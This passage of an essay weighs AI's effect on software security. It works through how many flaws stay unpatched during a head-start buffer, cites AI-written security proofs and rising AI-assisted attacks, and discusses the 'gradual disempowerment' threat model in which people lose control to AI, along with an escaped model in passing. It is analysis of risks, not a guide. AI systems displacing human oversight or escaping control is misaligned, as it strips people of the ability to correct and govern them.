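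The buffer may be too short for maintainers to fix every flaw that has been found. If there are *N* known flaws and maintainers fix *r* of them a month during a buffer of *T* months, *N* − *rT* remain open when attackers get the same tools. With 5,000 flaws, 400 fixes a month and an eight-month buffer, 1,800 remain. With a four-month buffer, 3,400 remain. A model that is better at finding flaws increases the number left open unless it also helps with the repairs.

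There are signs of that too. In October Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Such work used to take experts years. These proofs can rule out a whole type of flaw, but only for the properties someone thought to specify.

Attackers were using AI before the repairs were finished. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, often with cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The buffer was probably longer than the roughly five months between April, when Anthropic showed Mythos to selected partners, and September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, so attackers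 may still have lacked anything as good as Mythos.

The agency added that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests that adaptation can work, but people had known about those practices for years, which is a reason to doubt that they will adapt in time. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, so the number exploited should have roughly doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

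Adaptation reduced the damage but did not keep up with the danger. Society could tolerate that because a hacked company can usually recover, but it would be alarming if one of the unfixed flaws could cause a catastrophe. This record also came from an industry with decades of practice, paid experts and an agreed way of reporting problems, which few other parts of society have.

The obvious way to clear such a backlog is to let AI write, approve and install the fixes, but adapting this way can create a new danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and those that insist on human decisions lose out to competitors that don't. Narayanan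 and Kapoor's view suggests a reply, since they expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. People can also reserve some decisions for themselves, as Biden and Xi agreed to do with nuclear weapons. Such oversight works if the supervisors understand what they approve and their competitors have to follow the same rule. Slow adoption helps more against this gradual loss of control than against an escaped model, because people would have years to notice which decisions they had stopped making.
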